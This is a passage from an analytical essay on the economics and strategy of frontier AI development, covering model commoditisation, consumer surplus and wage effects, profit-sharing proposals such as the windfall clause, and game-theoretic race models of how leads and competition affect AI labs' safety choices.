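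Investors are betting on large profits. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. Anthropic has since sought a higher valuation. Such valuations make sense if the company pulls ahead of its rivals or locks in its customers, but not if it ends up selling tokens at cost.

### Commodity models in a concentrated industry

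Even if competition forced labs to sell tokens at cost, the price customers pay could still include monopoly profit for Nvidia, because a lab's costs include the chips it uses. Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, so a chip it sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply.

Cheap models can also lead to less competition in applications. The less a lab earns from tokens, the more it needs products that customers can't easily leave. Models can therefore be a commodity while a few powerful suppliers sell the chips and a few software companies have captive customers. Price wars could also make the model market more concentrated, if labs with weaker finances can't pay for the computing power they have reserved.

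Narayanan and Kapur want governments to set standards for moving data and agents between suppliers before customers become locked in. They think American and British competition authorities have paid too much attention to the lower layers of the industry and too little to applications. These standards would help a company move its assistant's memory to another lab, though both labs might still buy their chips from Nvidia.

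## What reaches users, workers and other countries

Cheap models move money from labs to the people and companies that buy AI. How widely the gains spread also depends on how they are divided between companies that buy AI and their workers, and between countries with frontier labs and countries without them.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss much of what users gain. Economists can estimate this gain, called consumer surplus, by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve, and the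 area under it is the average value of a month's use. Subscribers who gave up the tools would also save their fee, so the payment they would accept measures their gain after subtracting the fee.

In March 2026 the average user valued generative AI tools at $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer estimate of $183 billion, based on a survey of 2,000 people in July 2026. The estimate for July 2025 was $116 billion, and Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion. The total rose between March and July 2026 because more people used the tools, even though the average user valued them slightly less.

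A small group of users accounts for much of the estimated value. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12 per cent refused even $500. The method values a month of AI at $500 for each of those who refused, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them might want far more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and some people who turned down $500 might take it if the offer were real. The respondents also came from an online panel, and may be keener on AI than other users.

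Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus with the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies in 2025, and conclude that users keep most of the value. This is probably right, although the labs' revenue has grown very quickly since then. Investors also fund part of this gain, because OpenAI is losing about $11 billion a quarter while many of its users pay nothing. If investors stopped covering these losses, higher prices or worse free products could reduce what users gain.

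The survey question covered all AI tools at once. Someone who wants $100 to give up every chatbot might give up ChatGPT for almost nothing if Gemini were still available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value people placed on the tools did not differ significantly by which chatbot they used, or by whether they used one or several. This may mean that the tools are close substitutes for most people. A supplier with no competitors could charge for much of the value that users now get free.

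### When cheaper AI raises or lowers wages

Almost half of the users in the March survey used AI at work, and cheaper AI can raise or lower their wages. For example, a law firm might charge clients $10 to check a contract. Its clerk checks three contracts an hour and earns $30 an hour, and the firm has no other costs. If AI can check a contract alone, the firm won't pay the clerk more per contract than it would pay for the AI, so cheaper AI can lower the clerk's wage. If AI can't work alone but lets the clerk check six contracts an hour, each hour brings in $60 minus the price of the AI for those contracts, so cheaper AI leaves more money to pay the clerk.

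| Price of AI per contract | Most the firm would pay per hour if AI replaces the clerk | Most the firm would pay per hour if AI assists the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $30 | $30 |
| $4 | $12 | $36 |
| $1 | $3 | $54 |

If a law firm pays a clerk $10 to check each contract and the price of an AI check falls from $12 to $4, the firm can replace the clerk and save $6 per contract. If other law firms do the same and compete for clients, the price clients pay for a check falls to $4. The clients then keep the $6 instead of the firm, but the clerk still loses the work.

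A lab without rivals would charge just under $10 for this AI and keep almost the whole saving. The clerk could still earn nearly $30. Competition between labs pushes the wage down. For an AI that assists the clerk, a lab without rivals would charge just under $5, because above that price the clerk earns more for the firm by working alone. Competition would lower the price and leave room for a raise. Commoditisation is therefore worse for workers whom AI replaces and potentially better for those it assists.

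Even a clerk whom AI assists may not get the raise, because the firm has to pay more only if other firms are trying to hire the same clerks. If AI costs $4, competition for clients could also lower the price of a check to $9, and the clerk's hour would then be worth $30 again. Law firms will also need fewer clerks unless clients want twice as many contracts checked.

### What the American figures show about workers

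The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 per cent in the American nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, workers received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they receive less than half. Hourly pay and benefits still rose 1.0 per cent over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1 per cent.

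It's hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the fall in the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers. In S&P Global (2026), one economist blames heavy spending on AI equipment, whose returns go mostly to shareholders. But the labour share began falling in the early 2000s, long before today's models. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) found that the latest fall resembles those after earlier recessions. It happened within industries, not because the economy shifted towards industries that spend less on labour. This doesn't rule out AI, which could also lower the labour share within an industry.

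Some of the fall may come from how statisticians measure income. About a third of it reflects business owners who now report their own pay as profit to save tax, according to research described in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Customs duties also lower the measured share. If a company has $100 of sales and pays $60 to workers and $40 to owners, the labour share is 60 per cent. If a $5 duty raises sales to $105 and the company passes the $5 to the government, the measured share falls to 57 per cent, though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), expects cheap AI agents to reduce the labour share eventually because they can replace some workers almost perfectly. But after removing such taxes from the measure, he found no fall between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early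 2026. His data end before the latest record low.

Employment figures are also ambiguous. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. The researchers think AI may be responsible for some of it, but so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Another post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that some firms have hired less because of AI and others have hired people to help them use it, but that retraining is the most common response.

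The most direct evidence on how employers and workers divide the gains from AI comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared pay in these occupations with pay in others, before and after 2023. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the exposed occupations, and by 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter, but they found no effect on the number of jobs. They infer that firms are keeping the productivity gains by holding down wages. The comparison assumes that pay in both groups would have followed the same path without AI, which is doubtful so soon after the pandemic.

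If Edlich and Slok are right, cheap AI does not compensate the workers who lose from it. They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose at least $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The typical user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March survey valued AI at about $11 a month, or less than $140 a year. The country as a whole could gain far more than $28 billion while most of these workers end up worse off.

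### Large profits or gains with no owner to tax

A government could tax those who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, but how easily it can do so depends on who holds the gains. In the earlier example of a contract check that creates $9 of surplus, a lab without rivals keeps all $9, and a 50 per cent profits tax raises $4.50. If competing labs cut their prices until the $9 goes to someone checking the lease on a flat, that person gains without any transfer, but the profits tax raises nothing. If the buyer is a company, the government can tax its higher profit until competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers.

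Large profits are easier to tax, but they also give their owners the means to resist taxation. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic case in which a few AI companies come to control much of the world's mental work. They could then punish a hostile government or company by refusing it access, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. A government that waited for the profits to appear before taxing them might by then be unable to do so.

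Carvalho recommends competition policy, but two of the dangers he describes don't depend on the labs having market power. One is that people may stop learning skills that AI makes worthless. The other is that owners of wealth may become less willing to pay for public education and welfare, which they have supported partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If AI and robots could do that work, owners would have less reason to pay, even if fifty labs sold the AI at cost. Commodity models would weaken the labs' political power, but workers would still lose the political power they had because owners needed them.

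### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. Companies may be more willing to make this promise now than later, because it costs little while such profits are unlikely. The draft clause has brackets like an income tax, set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of it, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of it, and half of anything above that.

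In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. If fifty labs shared the same $5 trillion equally, each would make $100 billion and none would owe anything. In a true commodity market, the labs would not make such profits at all.

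World product is now roughly $125 trillion, so the clause would take effect at profits of about $125 billion a year. Four quarters like Anthropic's best so far would yield less than $4 billion in profit. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit is equivalent to about $260 billion a year, so a chipmaker would pass the threshold long before any independent lab. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe only about $1.4 billion a year.

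O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. They defend the clause because it could send money abroad and because it is easier to adopt, since it needs the consent of companies rather than political majorities. They also worry that a company might hide its profits or break its promise.

A windfall clause might also make AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In this model, each lab chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The fastest lab wins, and its *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second lab. The labs' "enmity", *e*, measures how bad it is for a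 lab to see a rival win, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If every lab knows the others' capabilities, the winner chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If Δ is 0.1 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20 per cent.

If the winner has pledged to give away a share τ of the prize, losing is less bad for the other labs, because part of the prize goes to causes they also value. Bova and colleagues show that the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), where *d* is how bad the labs consider a donation to these causes, on the same scale as enmity. If *d* is 0.2 and the labs pledge half the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 36 per cent. A pledge of five-sixths makes disaster impossible in the model. The leader also gains from such a pledge, but only because it values the donations. A guaranteed sixth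 of the prize is worth slightly less to it than a 20 per cent chance of the whole, and the value it places on donating the rest more than makes up the difference.

O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets are much too low to have this effect. The company in their example gives away just under a tenth of its profit, which would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 20 per cent to about 22. Bova and colleagues' result also depends on every competitor signing and on the winner keeping its word, and the winner might be powerful enough to ignore a court. A lab that mainly wants power or prestige, or fears what a rival would do with the technology, would still race even if it had to give away the money.

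### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public investment fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends to the public and support housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, though Sanders's plan is much larger. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. That is about fifteen times the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic that PitchBook examined, so much of the fund would probably consist of shares in large technology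 companies rather than independent labs.

Shares have an advantage over a profits tax because a company can be worth a great deal before it makes any profit. But shares would lose most of their value if competition kept profits low, so the government would have mixed motives about promoting competition. If weaker competition let the labs charge Americans an extra $1 billion, the public would gain $500 million as half-owner and lose $1 billion as customers. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with such a stake would never let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that labs may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. The bill may also be unconstitutional, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US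 bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

A government could instead tax the computing power that AI uses. This would raise money even if every lab sold at cost, so it suits a commodity market better than a windfall clause or a public stake. But labs selling at cost would have to pass the tax on to buyers, who would lose some of the benefit of cheap AI.

### Countries without a frontier lab

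A country without a frontier lab gains from low prices like any other buyer, but AI that is cheap in a rich country may not be cheap in a poor one. If AI checks a contract for $4, it saves money for a London law firm whose clerks cost $10 per contract. It saves nothing for a firm in a poorer country that pays a clerk $6 an hour to check three contracts an hour, because the clerk costs only $2 per contract.

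If the price of AI falls to $1, the clerk's employer can save money too, but the clerk's wage is at risk. If the clerk works for foreign clients, the saving goes abroad while the clerk's country loses wages, export earnings and income tax. Countries that sell office work to richer ones could therefore lose from commoditisation even though it gives them cheap AI.

Foreign customers can also lose access, as they did when the American order of June 2026 cut them off from Anthropic's best models. The more a country gains from AI, the more it loses if a supplier withdraws access, so a large consumer surplus can also give the supplier's government power over that country. That power is much weaker if the country can switch to another supplier, an open model or the pooled model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose.

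Even with cheap and secure access, these countries would have little of the AI industry's profit to tax, because labs and chipmakers mostly earn it elsewhere. They can tax sales of AI to their residents, though the buyers would probably bear much of the cost, and they can tax local companies that become more profitable by using AI. Sanders's fund would pay Americans. If half of the labs' customers were foreign, the extra $1 billion in the earlier example would cost Americans nothing overall, because the $500 million they gained as owners would cancel what they lost as customers. Foreign customers would lose the other $500 million and receive nothing from the fund.

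According to *Democratising AI* (2023), one aim of sharing AI profits is to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening. The windfall clause could help without a global tax authority, but only if a company became profitable enough to owe something. Until then, poorer countries' gains will depend mostly on what their own companies and public services can do with AI, and on whether any workers it replaces can find other jobs.

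## Does a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

A lab that is ahead has room for some caution, but how much depends on how its closest rival would respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives this from the race model that Bova and colleagues later extended with a windfall clause.

### How much safety a lead can pay for

In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team's score is *c* − *s*, where *c* is its capability, or how fast it could go without any precautions, and *s* is its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of its rivals, where *e* is their enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

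Suppose both teams in a two-team race know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win a prize worth 1 with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

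(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, because it is already winning and less safety would only add to the risk of disaster.

For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead when enmity is 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of a prize worth 1. Staying behind gives it a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, overtaking would be worth 0.3 to the follower and staying behind only 0.25, so the follower would do better to overtake.

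In this model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until the lead equals the enmity. Beyond that point, a bigger lead makes no difference because the leader is already completely safe.

The model subtracts safety from capability, so it measures both in the same units, and we can convert them into time. Suppose complete safety would take 12 months of work. A two-month lead is then a Δ of one sixth, and the leader does a third of the work if enmity is 0.5 and a sixth of it if enmity is 1. The top American labs are probably within a few months of one another, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, so on these numbers the leader would do only a small part of it. But the conversion assumes that every month of safety work removes the same amount of risk. If the first few months remove most of it, a short lead reduces risk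 by more.

### What an average lead buys

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk before anyone knows which team will be ahead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the leader's expected advantage over the next team is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. This is because *n* such numbers divide the interval into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The expected advantage is therefore one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

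When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is about 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. When enmity is 0.5, those risks fall to about 42 and 67 per cent. Halving enmity doesn't quite double the average safety, because at the lower enmity a lead of 0.5 is enough for maximum safety.

These figures assume that abandoning all precautions would speed a team up by as much as the gap between the best and worst possible teams, so they are not forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, the risk with two teams and an enmity of 1 would fall from 67 to 42 per cent, because the follower would more often be too far behind to catch up by dropping precautions.

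### Why knowing the standings can add to the danger

So far, each team has known both its own capability and its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 |
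|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In all three cases, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team will take a large risk if a rival is close behind.

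When enmity is 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can raise its safety level to 0.7, but if the rival is at 0.85, it cuts the level to 0.05. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes a leader safer when its lead is large and much more dangerous when its lead is narrow. Whether this information improves safety on average depends on enmity and on how widely the teams' capabilities vary, as the table shows.

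A lab needs to know that it is ahead before it can use its lead, but knowing where its rivals stand could make a closely matched lab hurry. AI labs can test only their rivals' released models, so they are somewhere between the cases in the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging secrecy when enmity is high, but add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

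### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by any amount is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead modelled a race between two states in which the one behind can win by luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 5, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/*e*, as before.

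More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a state's chances. Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. In less decisive races, two closely matched states that know each other's capabilities can see that cutting corners won't guarantee victory, so both become much more careful. A state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change its behavior.

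Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore agree with the earlier warning about openness when the rivals are bitter and a small advantage decides the race, but reject it when luck matters more. They also found that states do at least as well knowing nothing about capabilities as knowing only their own.

It isn't clear how decisive the race between AI labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and the path ahead is clear, which fits labs that train larger versions of models they understand. But Google and OpenAI repeatedly took first place from each other in the winter of 2025–26, which suggests that a small lead does very little to decide who wins. That could change if AI begins to do most of the research and an early advantage compounds.

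### A race among volunteers

In these models, everyone calculates perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a similar game. They recruited paid participants online and paired them, and each player ran a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

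The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

A lead of half a step was enough to win this race. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. With the 60 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 103 points, after allowing for the risk of a setback.

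Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. They were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that players would be. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

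The finding in the study's title comes from a later search for other patterns. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both had played Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore choose it 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind.

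But the study's title overstates the evidence. The effect is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (*p* = 0.113). It also reverses when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. In that case, each step of lead increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19 per cent. Some players who got ahead by taking risks may simply have kept taking them.

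Even a stronger result would be weak evidence of how labs behave. The players were competing for £2, and they could not talk to each other or agree to slow down. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind risked almost nothing by choosing Unsafe. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would hurt people who had no part in the race. Boards, safety staff and sometimes governments also influence a lab's choices. The experiment does show that the rules of a race and a rival's example can be enough to make people take a lot of risk, even if they don't enjoy it.

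### What Anthropic did with Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic believed its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large jump in capability.

Instead, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

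After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of them had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic pointed to the software industry's custom of withholding details of a new flaw for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available, to give users time to update.

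Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers could already get equally good tools elsewhere, and Anthropic had little or no lead in this area.

The restriction on the strongest abilities has lasted, but the model itself soon went on sale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which announced the project's extension to more organisations, said the company was working as quickly as it could towards a general release, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but it passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

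By SemiAnalysis's figures, OpenAI held back GPT-4 for almost twice as long after training as Anthropic held back Fable 5, and OpenAI had a much bigger lead over its rivals. This is consistent with longer leads allowing more caution, but it is only two cases, and labs need some of that time to prepare any product for sale.

Restricted releases also have a commercial explanation. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz describes Glasswing as the start of a pattern in which labs choose partners, cut off rivals and ration their best models. "Access, not price, is the new scarcity at the frontier," he writes. After using up their free credits, Glasswing participants paid $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Limiting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by distillation. Fable 5 diverts requests that look like distillation attempts, a safeguard that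 protects Anthropic's lead at least as much as it protects the public.

Both explanations may be true, because Anthropic could protect hospitals and banks while winning them as customers. OpenAI has restricted its best models for cybersecurity in a similar way, and Tunguz notes that it did so with the GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. So a lab may hold back a model because of government pressure or commercial advantage, whether or not it has a lead. A lab would give stronger evidence of caution by keeping a model off the market while a rival sold an equally good one.

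Glasswing also delayed a product without necessarily slowing research. In the race model, safety slows a team down. A lab that withholds a model from customers gives up revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one, perhaps with chips that would otherwise be serving customers. METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up by October, so Anthropic did not use its lead in April to slow development.

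### Leaders that pressed on

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two older races in which the leader did not know it was ahead. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some kept worrying until the first test in July 1945. The United States took such risks partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

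This supports the idea that a leader will slow down only if it knows it is ahead. But the United States went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered. It was still at war with Japan, and its enormous project was close to completion. A race may therefore continue even after the rival that prompted it is gone.

The missile race of the 1950s is a clearer case. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

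Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show that secrecy can make a leader think it is behind, and so race. Their model fits less well with what happened next. The Americans learned they had a tenfold lead but kept building, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. This shows that a government may use a lead to get further ahead. It doesn't disprove the link between a lead and safety, because building more missiles isn't the same as building them carelessly.

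### A careful leader and a reckless follower

A lead is most likely to improve safety if it is long compared with the time safety work takes, and if the leader knows it is ahead and slows its research as well as its sales. Even then, the follower may cancel out some of the benefit.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower's safety level is always lower than the leader's. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when the race is fully decisive, the follower's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 1, the follower takes no precautions, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the model because the follower always loses and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but neither assumption is safe for AI.

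A lead can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the losing lab also uses its AI. Suppose two labs are level, and each has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it uses its AI. Then one pulls ahead and raises its chance to 80 per cent, while the other cuts safety to catch up and lowers its chance to 30 per cent. If only the winner uses its AI, and the leader wins 70 per cent of the time, the overall chance of avoiding disaster rises from 60 to 65 per cent. If both labs use their AI and their risks are independent, the overall chance falls from 36 to 24 per cent.

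Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's choices matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state has less reason to take precautions, because its rival's carelessness could cause a disaster anyway. This effect can halve the level of safety both states choose if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own capability.

How much risk a follower takes depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower will use one while still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. The most dangerous lead may therefore be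 one that is too long for a very hostile rival to overcome safely but short enough for it to overcome by taking risks. The American lead over China could be like this, and if so, extending it slightly could increase the danger.

Reducing enmity avoids this problem because it makes both sides more careful. In a fully decisive race where the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the follower's is 0.05. Doubling the lead raises these levels to 0.5 and 0.1. Halving enmity instead raises them to 0.5 and 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects, and the pledges to share profits that Bova and colleagues studied would work the same way.

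## Does adding competitors make development less safe?

Armstrong and colleagues found more danger with five teams than with two, because the leader's average lead shrinks as teams join. A new AI lab also gives each existing lab one more rival that could win the market, and it may take chips and researchers from those labs or bring its own. Three economic models from 2026 examine these effects, but they differ on what a new lab brings, who bears the losses from a catastrophe, and whether a company can learn from its rivals' mistakes.

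### Dividing the same resources among more labs

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that companies racing to build AGI divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of finishing first. Safety work lowers the risk of "doom", their term for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

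Rivals make speed more attractive because a company that goes faster can take some of their chance of winning. A company with no rivals will win anyway, so speed only gets it the prize sooner. One of two equal companies has a 50 per cent chance of winning and could gain up to 50 percentage points by going faster, while one of five has a 20 per cent chance and could gain up to 80 points.

Dividing resources also spreads safety work thinly if companies don't share it. Suppose an industry has 100 researchers, 60 of them working on safety. If one company employs them all, its AGI will benefit from the work of 60 safety researchers. If five companies employ 20 researchers each, in the same proportions, the winner's AGI will benefit from the work of only 12, even though nobody has become less careful.

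Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. With fewer companies than this, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for them. With more, the risk is so high that the expected value is negative, but the companies race anyway.

For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, and doom is worth −200 to every company, whoever causes it. If the risk of doom is 25 per cent, building AGI has an expected value of 25. If more competition raises the risk to 40 per cent, the expected value falls to −20, and a company facing that risk without rivals would stop. But if a rival is going ahead regardless, a company that stays out still faces the 40 per cent risk and has no chance of building safe AGI first, so its expected value is −80. Joining the race with an even chance of winning raises that to −50, if the risk stays the same. Both companies would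 be better off if neither built AGI.

This may explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to compete. Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the policy school UChicago Harris, adds in an article from the school (2026) that such executives may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A limit on every company would free each from the pressure to cut safety work.

Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom on arrival when there are fewer companies than the critical number, but raises it when there are more.

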